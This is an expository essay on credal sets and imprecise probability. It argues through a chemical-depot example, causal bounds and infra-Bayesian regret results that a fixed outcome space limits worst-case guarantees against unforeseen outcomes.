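# Fixed outcome spaces as a limit of credal sets and imprecise probability

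## What is a credal set, and what does a fixed outcome space commit it to?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not justify choosing just one. If a forecaster's data support only a chance of rain between 20% and 40%, the forecaster can calculate with every distribution in that range and report the lowest and highest results. Credal sets are a basic tool of imprecise probability, the branch of probability theory that deals with partial information. Statisticians, engineers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists use them.

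All the distributions in a credal set cover the same list of possible results, so the set can express doubt about how likely those results are. People disagree about whether it can also express doubt about the list itself. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a worst case, for example to plan a warehouse or prove that an AI system is safe.

### Outcomes, variables and distributions

Suppose a year at a chemical depot has one of three outcomes: normal (nothing goes wrong), leak or fire. A year with both a leak and a fire counts as a fire. The losses are 0, 10 and 100 units of money, respectively.

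The *outcome space*, Ω, is the set of mutually exclusive results to which probabilities are assigned. Here Ω = {normal, leak, fire}. Some authors call it the "sample space" or "possibility space". An *event* is any subset of Ω, such as {leak, fire}, the event that something goes wrong. A *variable* is a function that assigns a value to each outcome, such as the loss L, with L(normal) = 0, L(leak) = 10 and L(fire) = 100. In a model with several variables, an outcome is one combination of their values, so choosing the variables and their possible values also determines the outcome space.

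A *distribution* p gives each outcome x a number p(x), subject to two conditions:

p(x) ≥ 0 for every x in Ω, and Σ p(x) = 1, where the sum runs over all of Ω.

The probability of an event A is the sum of p(x) over the outcomes in A. The expectation of a variable f under p is its average, with the probabilities as weights:

E_p(f) = Σ p(x) f(x).

All of this is textbook material, and *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026), a series of summer school lectures, builds the theory of credal sets directly on it. The second condition, which gives the whole list probability 1, is the important one here.

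### Why one distribution may not be enough

Critics of using a single distribution usually object that it represents ignorance in the same way as knowledge of even odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts two coins. One is known to be fair, and a hundred tosses have come up heads about half the time. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. The probability of heads should be about one half for the first coin, and symmetry suggests one half for the second as well, since no evidence favours either side.

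Even with a distribution over the coin's possible biases, the prediction is the same whether we know the coin is fair or know nothing about its bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show this in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Let α be the coin's chance of heads. If every α between 0 and 1 is equally probable, the predicted probability of heads is the average of α, which is 1/2. If α is certain to be 1/2, the prediction is also 1/2. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

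They add a second difficulty, specific to the uniform distribution. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 3 metres. Spreading probability evenly over the side gives a chance of 1/2 that the side is below 2 metres, which is the same as the volume being below 8 cubic metres. Spreading it evenly over the volume, which runs from 1 to 27 cubic metres, gives that event a chance of 7/26, or about 0.27. Someone ignorant of the side is equally ignorant of the volume, yet the two uniform distributions give the same event different probabilities.

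Defenders of the single distribution reply that its conditional probabilities do capture the difference in evidence between the coins. One more head barely changes the estimate for the well-tested coin but changes the estimate for the unknown one a good deal. That seems right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not justify a preference for betting on the fair coin, which many people have and which does not seem foolish. Credal sets represent the difference directly, since the probability of heads is exactly 0.5 for the first coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the second.

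John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be compared numerically, and the statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can be placed only within an interval. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term "credal set" and gave the credal set approach much of its present form, starting with *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* then developed the approach into a general theory of statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the field's current name owes much to that book.

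### Credal sets and their bounds

A credal set C is a non-empty, closed and convex set of distributions on one outcome space Ω. Convex means that if p and q belong to C, so does every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. Closed means that C contains its own boundary, so that the smallest and largest values below exist. For an event A and a variable f:

- lower probability of A = the minimum of p(A) over all p in C
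- upper probability of A = the maximum of p(A) over all p in C
- lower expectation of f = the minimum of E_p(f) over all p in C
- upper expectation of f = the maximum of E_p(f) over all p in C

The upper probability of an event A is 1 minus the lower probability of its complement, because p(A) and p(not A) add up to 1 for every p in the credal set.

Not everyone accepts convexity, because two events that are independent under both p and q need not be independent under a mixture of them. If each event has probability 1/3 under p and 2/3 under q, the equal mixture gives them a joint probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. Levi kept the requirement regardless. It matters little here, since a mixture of two distributions on Ω is also a distribution on Ω.

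Now the depot. Suppose its records and an engineer's judgement support only these bounds: the probability of a leak lies in [0.01, 0.05], and the probability of a fire lies in [0.001, 0.004]. The credal set contains every distribution that respects both, with a normal year taking up whatever probability is left over. The expected loss under any member is

E_p(L) = 0 × p(normal) + 10 × p(leak) + 100 × p(fire).

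Because this is linear in p, its smallest and largest values occur at corners of the set, and there are only four of those.

| p(normal) | p(leak) | p(fire) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.986 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| 0.949 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| 0.946 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.9 |

The lower expected loss is 0.2 and the upper is 0.9. Something goes wrong with lower probability 0.011 and upper probability 0.054. A cautious owner can set aside 0.9 a year, knowing that no distribution in the set gives a higher expected annual loss.

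### The widest possible set

If the owner loses confidence in the engineer and the records, the natural response is to widen the set. One standard way is to choose a central distribution p and a fraction δ, and include (1 − δ)p + δq for every distribution q on Ω. If p assigns probability 0.03 to a leak and 0.0025 to a fire, the expected loss under p is 0.55. Setting δ to 0.1 raises the upper expected loss to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10.5. The wider set still makes no allowance for unforeseen outcomes, because every q is a distribution over normal, leak and fire.

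The largest credal set is the *vacuous set*, which contains every distribution on Ω. It represents complete ignorance within Ω. Each of the three outcomes has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, and the expected loss can be anything from 0 to 100.

The vacuous set seems to represent the greatest possible ignorance about three given outcomes. Snow (2013), in *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief*, calls this ignorance "invincible" because almost no evidence can overcome it. For example, an inspection report might be a hundred times more likely before a normal year than before a leak or a fire. Some members of the vacuous set start with p(normal) = 0, and Bayes' rule keeps it at 0, so the lower probability of a normal year is still 0 after the report.

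And yet this most ignorant of sets remains perfectly certain of one thing. Every member satisfies

p(normal) + p(leak) + p(fire) = 1,

so the lower probability of the whole list is 1. A limit on the loss follows at once. No listed loss exceeds 100, hence for every member

E_p(L) = Σ p(x) L(x) ≤ 100 × Σ p(x) = 100.

The same limit follows from the axioms of the general theory. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, starts from a set Ω of "possibilities under consideration". His first axiom requires the lower expectation of any quantity to be at least its smallest value on Ω. The upper expected loss therefore cannot exceed the largest loss on Ω, as applying the axiom to the negative of the loss shows.

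Enlarging a credal set never adds an outcome. Going from the engineer's bounds to the vacuous set raised the upper expected loss from 0.9 to 100, and it can't go higher because the vacuous set already contains every distribution on Ω. The owner also can't use the model to find out how probable it is that the year turns out in none of the three ways. Within Ω that event is the empty set, so, like a contradiction, it has probability 0 under every distribution in the credal set.

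### Where the certainty comes from

The standard betting argument for the probability axioms does not show that the list of outcomes is complete. In the version that Quaeghebeur presents, a gambler names a fair price for a ticket on each outcome, which pays 1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The gambler must then buy or sell at those prices, as a bookmaker chooses. A full set of tickets pays exactly 1 whichever outcome occurs, so the gambler avoids a sure loss only if the prices add up to exactly 1. If they add up to more, the bookmaker profits by selling the gambler the full set, and if they add up to less, the bookmaker profits by buying it.

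The argument depends on the phrase "whichever outcome occurs", which assumes that one of the tickets wins. If the depot's year turns out in some fourth way, all three tickets are worthless, and a gambler who paid 1 for the set has lost 1 even though the prices were coherent. The argument shows how to distribute probability over a list of outcomes already accepted as complete, but it gives no reason to accept that the list is complete.

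In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (2007), Levi defines a credal state relative to a state of full belief, which is everything the person takes as true without reservation. These full beliefs fix what counts as a serious possibility, and every distribution in the credal state must give probability 1 to whatever follows from them. On this view, the depot owner's certainty that the year will be normal, bring a leak, or bring a fire is an input to the credal set, so adding distributions to the set cannot weaken it. The owner can still revise that certainty, since Levi allows people to change their full beliefs for good reason, but doing so changes what the owner takes for granted and comes before any question about which distributions to include.

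Every model takes something for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws marbles from an urn to estimate the proportions of colours, and assumes that they are seeing the colours correctly. Snow assumes that one of his listed alternatives is true. He thinks this assumption is not very restrictive, because one of the alternatives could be a residual outcome, "none of the others".

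### Two kinds of ignorance, and two ways for a list to grow

The depot owner might not know how probable the listed outcomes are. They also might not know which outcomes there are, or which variables a description of the depot should include. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin. Repeated tosses under stable conditions let an observer estimate the coin's bias and put an interval around the estimate. A new rule that can make a toss "invalid" introduces the second kind of uncertainty, because it adds a third possible result. They note that in practical classification problems, too, some classes disappear and new ones emerge over time.

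In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object is toothpaste? The onlooker has both kinds of ignorance, because they don't know the probabilities and would struggle to list what else might be in the bag.

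Ignorance of the second kind takes two forms, depending on how discovering the missing item changes the list. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) takes the distinction from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. In a *refinement*, the space of possibilities stays the same and the person learns to describe finer events within it. In an *expansion*, the space grows from Ω to Ω ∪ Ω′, where Ω′ contains the new possibilities.

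Walley has a homely example of refinement. A football match can end in a win, a draw or a loss, and one may go on to distinguish draws with goals from draws without. At the depot, suppose an engineer points out that leaks have two causes, corroded valves and punctured drums. "Leak" splits into "leak from a valve" and "leak from a drum". Each new outcome lies wholly inside an old one, and the old bounds still apply to the sum:

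0.01 ≤ p(leak from a valve) + p(leak from a drum) ≤ 0.05.

As an example of expansion, suppose one of the stored powders gives off a toxic gas when rainwater gets into it. Nothing leaks or burns, but the gas drifts over the neighbouring houses and causes a loss of 1,000. This outcome is not a type of leak, fire or normal year. Carrying the old distributions over unchanged to the longer list {normal, leak, fire, toxic gas} gives "toxic gas" probability 0 in every distribution, in both the vacuous set and the engineer's.

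Which of the two has happened depends partly on what the old words meant. If "normal" had been shorthand for "no leak and no fire", the year of the toxic gas would always have counted as normal. The discovery would then refine "normal", and the owner's mistake would be having assigned it a loss of 0.

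## Which missing variables can a credal set already allow for?

A credal set can allow for a missing variable if the variable only makes listed outcomes more or less probable. Valve corrosion is such a variable if its only effect is to cause leaks. Groundwater pollution is not, because it brings its own loss in addition to any loss from the listed outcomes (a normal year, a leak or a fire). A fixed outcome space is therefore a problem only for missing variables that add new outcomes.

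### From finer outcomes to listed ones

A finer space W can describe the same years in more detail than the listed outcome space Ω. A map m sends each outcome w in W to the listed outcome m(w) that it belongs to. If W records the state of the valves as well as the kind of year, m sends both "corroded, leak" and "sound, leak" to "leak".

A distribution q on W induces a distribution p on Ω by addition:

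p(x) = Σ q(w), where the sum runs over all w with m(w) = x.

Any set D of distributions on W therefore induces a set C of distributions on Ω. If D is closed and convex, so is C, because both spaces are finite here and adding up probabilities is linear. When the map only drops variables from a longer list, C is what *Composition of Credal Sets via Polyhedral Geometry* (2017) calls the *marginal credal set*.

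Now suppose the loss depends only on the listed outcome, so that a finer outcome w costs L(m(w)). For any q in D,

E_q(loss) = Σ q(w) L(m(w)) = Σ p(x) L(x) = E_p(L).

The first sum runs over W and the second over Ω. They are equal because the finer outcomes that belong to the same x all have loss L(x), and their probabilities add up to p(x).

Each q in D thus gives the same expected loss as the p it induces, and every p in C comes from some q in D. The two sets therefore produce the same expected losses, including the same upper and lower expected losses. They also give the same upper and lower probabilities for any event made up of listed outcomes, because we can set L to 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere.

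This argument holds for any W, and the person using C need not know any of W's outcomes. C can also be extended to W. The largest set of distributions on W that induces C contains every q whose induced distribution lies in C. This set is the *vacuous extension* of C, and it represents knowing C and nothing else about the finer detail.

The vacuous set on Ω allows for the most missing variables, because every distribution on every finer space induces one of its members. It covers any hidden cause of leaks and fires, however strong, but it also gives the depot an upper expected loss of 100.

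### Unnoticed corrosion at the depot

Suppose corrosion raises the probability of a leak from 0.01 to 0.05 and has no other effect. Nobody at the depot has thought of it. If θ is the probability that the valves are corroded, then

p(leak) = 0.05θ + 0.01(1 − θ) = 0.01 + 0.04θ.

Total ignorance about corrosion means θ can be anything from 0 to 1, so p(leak) ranges over exactly the engineer's interval, [0.01, 0.05]. If the probability of a fire stays between 0.001 and 0.004 whatever the state of the valves, the six-outcome space induces the engineer's whole credal set. The upper expected loss is 0.9 on either space, reached when the valves are certainly corroded and fire has probability 0.004.

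An engineer who has seen good and bad depots, and so puts the probability of a leak between 0.01 and 0.05, has allowed for corrosion, badly trained staff, a careless supplier and a wet winter, even without knowing about them. The probability of a leak is an average of its probabilities under each combination of hidden circumstances, and an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. The engineer's bounds therefore hold as long as the probability of a leak stays between 0.01 and 0.05 under every combination.

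That condition can easily fail when the bounds come from data. Suppose a company has run 500 depots for 20 years, all with new valves, and has recorded 100 leaks in those 10,000 depot-years. A standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly probability of a leak runs from about 0.008 to 0.012. With the fire bounds as before, the upper expected loss is 10 × 0.012 + 100 × 0.004 = 0.52. If the valves then age and the probability of a leak rises to 0.05, the expected loss can reach 0.9. Data collected while a hidden variable stayed constant contain no information about its effect, so more records from new valves would have made the bounds worse by narrowing the interval around 0.01.

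Even so, this is a mistake about which distributions to include. Many distributions on Ω have p(leak) = 0.05, and the company left them out. A wider set on the same three outcomes would have corrected the mistake.

### Hidden causes in causal inference

Researchers who study cause and effect rely heavily on this kind of absorption. They want to know what an intervention would do, but an unobserved common cause can make the raw data misleading. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 conference paper later put online, Balke and Pearl (2013) derived bounds that hold for any such cause.

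Balke and Pearl consider a trial in which people do not always take the treatment they are randomly assigned. The listed variables are the assignment, the treatment taken and the response, each with two values. A hidden variable U stands for everything else that affects both whether people take the treatment and how they respond. They leave the possible values of U open, and assume only that U is independent of the assignment and that the assignment affects the response only through the treatment taken.

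They then sort people by behaviour. A person can react to an assignment in four ways: always take the treatment, never take it, do as assigned, or do the opposite. A person can also respond to the treatment in four ways, which makes 16 types of person. Every value of U, whatever it measures, puts a person in one of these types. Each observed frequency is a sum of type probabilities. The distributions over types that match the observed frequencies form a credal set, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest treatment effect within it.

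Their fictitious example is an antacid called PeptAid, which a marketer mails to 10% of a city's households. Half of the people who take it develop an ulcer within a month, compared with 26% of those who don't, so the antacid looks harmful. But people whose stomachs already hurt may be more likely both to take an antacid and to develop an ulcer. The data are as follows.

| Result | Share, no sample sent | Share, sample sent |
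|---|---|---|
| Did not take it, no ulcer | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Took it, no ulcer | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Did not take it, ulcer | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Took it, ulcer | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The bounds put the average effect of taking PeptAid on the probability of an ulcer between −0.23 and −0.15. It prevents ulcers, whatever the hidden common cause may be. The upper end comes from five entries in the table:

−0.67 + 0.14 + 0.02 + 0.32 + 0.04 = −0.15.

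Writing each entry as a sum of type probabilities shows that this total equals the treatment effect plus nonnegative terms, so the effect cannot exceed the total. No one can tighten the bound of −0.15 without further assumptions, because some mixture of the 16 types matches the table and attains it.

*Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) makes the link with credal sets explicit by showing how to turn a structural causal model and its data into a credal network that gives exactly the same bounds. In a structural causal model, each listed variable is a fixed function of other listed variables and of hidden ones, and all the randomness comes from the hidden ones. A credal network is a graph in which each variable has a credal set, or a table of them.

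In their smallest example, a hidden variable has three values. The first produces result A, and the other two produce result B. If A occurs a third of the time, the first value must have probability 1/3, while the other two can share the remaining 2/3 in any proportion. This method works backwards through the map from W to Ω, starting with a distribution on the listed results and collecting every hidden distribution that induces it. B has probability 2/3 under all of these hidden distributions, but the second hidden value can have any probability from 0 to 2/3.

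Most such methods need a graph showing which listed variable affects which. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, do not need one. They allow a single hidden variable to influence all the listed variables at once, and they use the question itself to determine the order in which the listed variables can affect each other. They also prove that listed variables the question does not mention can be dropped without changing the bounds. The bounds are generally wider than those a graph would give, because the method assumes less.

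Any error in the data carries over into all of these bounds, just as it did into the company's estimate. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* with records of 700 patients. Published formulas put the probability that a patient would recover if treated, and only if treated, at no more than 0.015. They then construct a model that could have generated the same records but gives a probability of 0.15. The warning is sound, but the example is weaker than the paper suggests. Under the constructed model, about 64 of the 120 untreated women would be expected to recover, but only 13 did, so few statisticians would keep that model after seeing the data.

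### Why an unknown hidden variable can be finite

The 16 types can stand in for any hidden variable, even a continuous quantity or several quantities together, because two hidden values that lead to the same behaviour in the listed variables are interchangeable for every question about those variables. If the listed variables have finitely many values, they have finitely many ways to behave.

Suppose the depot's owner decides each year whether to have the valves serviced. Each full set of hidden circumstances, including the exact humidity on every day of the year, leads to one of three results if the valves are serviced and one of three if they are not, so the circumstances fall into 3 × 3 = 9 types.

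Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove this for every causal graph without cycles and show how many hidden values are enough. For each listed variable in a group that hidden causes tie together, they count the functions from its listed causes to its own values, then multiply the counts. For PeptAid, this gives 4 × 4 = 16. If hidden causes tie together a chain of three yes-or-no variables, each hidden variable needs at most 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values. With that many, the finite model can reproduce everything the original implies about interventions.

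Rosset, Gisin and Wolfe (2017) give a shorter argument, from physics, in *Universal bound on the cardinality of local hidden variables in networks*. The observed distribution is an average over the values of a hidden variable. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in a d-dimensional space is also an average of at most d + 1 of those points, so the other hidden values are unnecessary.

The argument applies to three observers who each report 0 or 1, where each pair shares one independent hidden variable. There are eight joint reports, so the simple version of the argument limits each hidden variable to nine values, and a refinement lowers the limit to six. In one example, the hidden variables range over all the numbers between 0 and 1, and each observer reports which of its two numbers is larger. The three reports are never all the same, and the other six combinations each have probability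 1/6. Hidden variables with at most six values each can reproduce these probabilities exactly.

All this work allows freedom only in the hidden variables. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026), for example, lets hidden variables take values in any domain but still assumes that the listed variables are discrete and finite.

### When the loss depends on the missing variable

Balke and Pearl write that their bounds prove PeptAid "beneficial to the population as a whole", which is right as far as ulcers go. But if PeptAid also damaged the kidneys, every entry in the table would be the same and the effect on ulcers would still lie between −0.23 and −0.15, even though the drug might do more harm than good. The bounds allow for any hidden cause of ulcers, but not for a harm that the trial did not list, such as kidney damage.

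The same can happen at the depot. Suppose the records count a year as normal whenever nobody reports a leak or a fire, but residue from the yard can wash into the groundwater in such a year and cost 5,000. "Normal" then splits into "clean", with a loss of 0, and "polluted", with a loss of 5,000. Each finer outcome still maps to one listed outcome, and the engineer's bounds are still correct. But the loss no longer depends only on the listed outcome, because a normal year can have either loss.

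We can still work out the upper expected loss for someone who knows the credal set C and nothing about the finer detail. Write Lmax(x) for the largest loss that any finer outcome within x can bring. Then

upper expected loss = the maximum, over all p in C, of Σ p(x) Lmax(x).

It can't be higher, since no finer outcome within x costs more than Lmax(x). A distribution that puts all of p(x) on the costliest finer outcome within each x attains it. At the depot, Lmax(normal) is 5,000, so the worst case has as many normal years as the bounds allow:

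5,000 × 0.989 + 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 4,945.2.

The owner had calculated 0.9. The distribution that gives 4,945.2 previously gave the lowest expected loss, 0.2. Its loss is now so high because fewer leaks and fires mean more normal years, and for all the owner knows, every normal year is polluted.

That figure applies under total ignorance about pollution, and evidence that pollution is rare would lower it. To get the upper expected loss below 1, the owner would need to know that pollution occurs in fewer than about one normal year in 47,000. An owner who has never thought about groundwater has no reason to look for that evidence.

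Adding more distributions on Ω doesn't help. If one normal year in ten brings pollution, the true expected loss is over 470, above the vacuous set's limit of 100.

Imprecise probability can leave an event without a definite probability, but the event has to be in the outcome space. *Systems of Precision* (Derr and Williamson, 2023) studies models that give precise probabilities to some events and only bounds to others. An owner might know that valves are corroded in 30% of years and that leaks happen in 2%, but not how often the two coincide. The credal set of all distributions that match both figures gives the combination a probability between 0 and 0.02.

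Derr and Williamson treat choosing which events get precise probabilities as part of the modelling, but those events are all subsets of a base set chosen beforehand. The space {normal, leak, fire} has eight subsets, and none of them separates polluted years from clean ones. *Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities* (2021) also starts from a given set of possibilities, treating lower expectations as information about a particular group of variables and their possible values. One can extend that information to a larger group only after specifying which variables it includes.

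### If "normal" means "none of the others"

A defender of credal sets can reply that "normal" means "no leak and no fire", which makes the list of outcomes exhaustive by logic. Even things nobody has imagined then count as normal, so no discovery can show that the probabilities should have added up to less than 1. On this view, the mistake was in the loss assigned to an outcome and not in the outcome space.

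For some purposes, a credal set can fully allow for a missing variable. Suppose an insurer's policy pays 10 for a leak, 100 for a fire and nothing for anything else. Its upper expected payout is 0.9 a year. Polluted groundwater doesn't change that, because the contract makes the loss depend only on the listed outcomes, as the proof requires. A fire brigade that needs only the probability of a fire can likewise rely on the upper bound of 0.004.

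The depot's owner has no such contract and bears whatever happens. The two readings of "normal" put the owner's mistake in different places:

| Meaning of "normal" | Is the list complete? | Is a loss of 0 right for "normal"? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | No, a polluted year is missing | Yes |
| No leak and no fire | Yes, by logic | No, a polluted year costs 5,000 |

Both readings give the same calculation and the same wrong answer of 0.9. In Levi's terms, the owner no longer needs a full belief about the depot to give the list probability 1, because logic is enough. But assigning a loss of 0 to every year without a leak or a fire still requires a full belief about the depot, and that belief rules out the same harms as the incomplete list did.

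The owner could try being imprecise about the loss instead, by letting the loss in a year without a leak or a fire be anything from 0 to some limit M. For any M above 100, the upper expected loss is 0.989M + 0.2. That is 989.2 if the worst harm in such a year is the toxic gas from the previous section, with a loss of 1,000, and 4,945.2 if it is the groundwater, with a loss of 5,000. The credal set does not constrain M, and without a limit on the loss, the upper expected loss is infinite.

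If the law caps the owner's liability at 2,000, the owner's upper expected loss is 1,978.2, whatever form the harm takes. This bound is valid, but it is more than two thousand times the original 0.9, and it covers only the owner's financial loss, not the harm to the neighbours' health.

The defender can improve the reply by listing amounts of loss instead of kinds of accident: nothing, up to 10, up to 100, and more than 100. Every harm falls into one of these bands whatever its cause, so the credal set can allow for causes and harms that nobody has thought of. But the owner now needs an upper probability for "more than 100", and can't get one from the records of leaks and fires, since neither has ever caused a loss that large. The owner also needs a largest loss for that band, which is again M.

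## Can the outcome space be made large enough, in advance or as discoveries come?

The depot's owner missed the polluted groundwater because the outcomes did not distinguish a clean year from a polluted one, and missed the toxic gas because no outcome covered it. The obvious remedy is a larger outcome space. The owner could build one in advance, general enough to include accidents nobody has thought of, or could start with a short list and add to it after each discovery. Both approaches have well-developed theories, but the modeller must supply something before using any of them, often the same thing the owner lacked.

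### Naming events one at a time

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who developed much of the subjective theory of probability, started from *random quantities* rather than an outcome space. A random quantity is a definite number that a person doesn't know, such as next year's loss at the depot. People give fair prices for the quantities that interest them and can add more later. But as Wheeler notes in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, the possible combinations of values of the named quantities can serve as an outcome space, which makes this formulation mathematically equivalent to the usual one.

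If a person has coherent probabilities for some events and then names a new event E, the probabilities they can coherently give E form a closed interval. This is de Finetti's fundamental theorem. Sometimes the interval is a single point, and then, as *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) puts it, extending the probabilities to E comes "for free". For example, if a leak and a fire exclude each other, someone who has a probability for each already has one for "leak or fire".

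Suppose the owner gives a normal year probability 0.9675, a leak 0.03 and a fire 0.0025, and then thinks of groundwater pollution. Suppose also that water from the fire hoses always pollutes the ground, a leak may, and a normal year never does. The probability of pollution is then between 0.0025, if no leak causes it, and 0.0325, if every leak does. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, find these endpoints by linear programming and also allow the starting probabilities to be bounds. With the engineer's earlier bounds of 0.01 to 0.05 for a leak and 0.001 to 0.004 for a fire, the interval for pollution is [0.001, 0.054].

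The interval is only as informative as the owner's knowledge of how pollution relates to the listed outcomes. If every listed kind of year could occur with or without pollution, the interval is [0, 1].

The theorem does not help when the outcome space expands. The listed outcomes already take up all the probability, so the interval for the toxic gas is [0, 0]. To give it any other probability, the owner has to withdraw one of the old probabilities.

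De Finetti took the interval to mean that the probability of E is merely "not uniquely defined by the starting data", not that it is indeterminate. He held that a person who thinks harder can settle on a number. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) retells his comparison with a triangle of which we know only the longest and shortest sides. We can put bounds on its area, but we don't conclude that the area is indeterminate.

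The choice between the two readings affects what happens when the owner names a second event. Suppose the nearby river can be polluted only through the groundwater. From the owner's original three probabilities, the interval for river pollution is [0, 0.0325]. If the owner follows de Finetti and chooses 0.02 for groundwater pollution, that interval shrinks to [0, 0.02]. Vicig and Seidenfeld state that the order in which the owner chooses the two probabilities does not affect which pairs are possible. Someone who prefers to keep bounds can work out the lower probability of both events directly from the original three numbers. On either reading, the owner has to think of river pollution before giving it a probability or bounds.

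### Models with an unknown number of objects

Many models in computer science list every object in advance. An *open-universe* model instead treats the number of objects as random, so its possible worlds differ in what they contain. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a formal language for writing such models. Coauthor Stuart Russell later explained the approach in the review article *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015).

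A small example from the review has between one and three geological regions, each with zero to four houses. A region may or may not have an earthquake, and each house may or may not have a burglary and a ringing alarm. A region with h houses can therefore be in 2 × 4^h states. Adding these up for h from 0 to 4 gives 682, and the whole model has

682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374

possible worlds. A modeller who doesn't want to set a maximum can draw the number of regions from a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number some probability.

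This works well in practice. NET-VISA, an open-universe model built to help monitor the nuclear test ban treaty, does not require seismic events to be listed in advance. It infers how many have occurred from sensor detections, 90% of which are false alarms. In 2009 the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% of events between magnitudes 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%.

But somebody had already listed "seismic event" as a type, because every model in the BLOG language has to declare its types and the properties and relations that objects can have. Russell also compares this kind of inference to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from observations of Uranus. The same limit applies there, since astronomers already had the category "planet". Learning new properties and relations from data is harder, and Russell wrote in 2015 that little was known about how to make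 it computationally feasible.

An open-universe model of the depot could therefore allow for an unknown number of drums with unknown contents, but it could not infer that a powder gives off toxic gas in the rain unless the modeller had included a property of that kind.

The modeller could try a more general type, "hazard", and leave the number of hazards unknown. Each hazard would have a yearly probability and a loss. Leaks, fires and the toxic gas are all hazards, and so is anything else that could go wrong. I think this is the best use of an open universe for the owner's problem, but it still gives the owner no upper limit on the loss from an unfamiliar hazard.

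### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, largely with AI safety in mind. It starts from the familiar complaint that a Bayesian learner's predictions are generally guaranteed to converge on the truth only if one of its hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis gives a complete probability distribution over everything the learner will observe. For an agent in the physical world, probably none of the hypotheses is true, because the world includes the agent itself and other agents at least as complicated.

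In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a credal set, or a rule that assigns a credal set to each action. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0. The credal set contains every distribution that makes the even bits 0 with certainty, whatever it does with the odd ones. The hypothesis is still true if the odd bits follow a pattern too complicated for any computer.

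Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks why one shouldn't average over all the distributions in the set, as a Bayesian would. Kosoy answers that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits, and those can be wrong. One can always construct a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each odd position, a bit to which the average gives a probability of at most 1/2. The credal set makes no prediction about the odd bits, so no sequence of odd bits can contradict it.

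Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turn this into a theory of repeated decisions. In each round the agent chooses an action a, receives an observation o, and calculates its reward r(a, o), a number between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. M is true if the actual distribution in every round belongs to M(a), whatever happened before. That distribution may change from round to round and may depend on what the agent has done. In one of their examples, a household robot could have fixed probabilities for its own movements and sets of probabilities for what people do.

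That answers much of the complaint about Bayesian learning, because the truth only has to lie inside one of the sets, though this is still an assumption. A designer can make it trivially true by including a model that assigns the vacuous set to every action, but an agent that relies on that model is guaranteed only the worst-case reward of its best action.

### What the regret bounds promise

The best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew M is

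V(M) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over p in M(a) of E_p[r(a, o)].

The agent's *regret* after T rounds is T × V(M) minus its expected total reward. Appel and Kosoy prove, for two families of problems, that some algorithm keeps this regret below a constant times √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round is then at most proportional to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the bound on it by a factor of ten. In the long run, the agent does about as well as if it had known M from the start and maximized its worst-case expected reward.

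This is a weaker guarantee than doing as well as the best action in the real environment. If M allows an action's reward to be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, the guarantee counts that action as worth only 0.2, even if its actual reward is always 0.9. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker standard because an earlier result shows that, for some problems of this kind, regret measured against the best action must grow exponentially with the length of the task. They also point out that several models can be true at once, and the bound then holds for the one with the highest guaranteed reward.

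Their algorithm is too slow to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm with √T regret for a special case, in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis consists of linear equations for the average outcome. It also shows that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists for them unless P equals NP.

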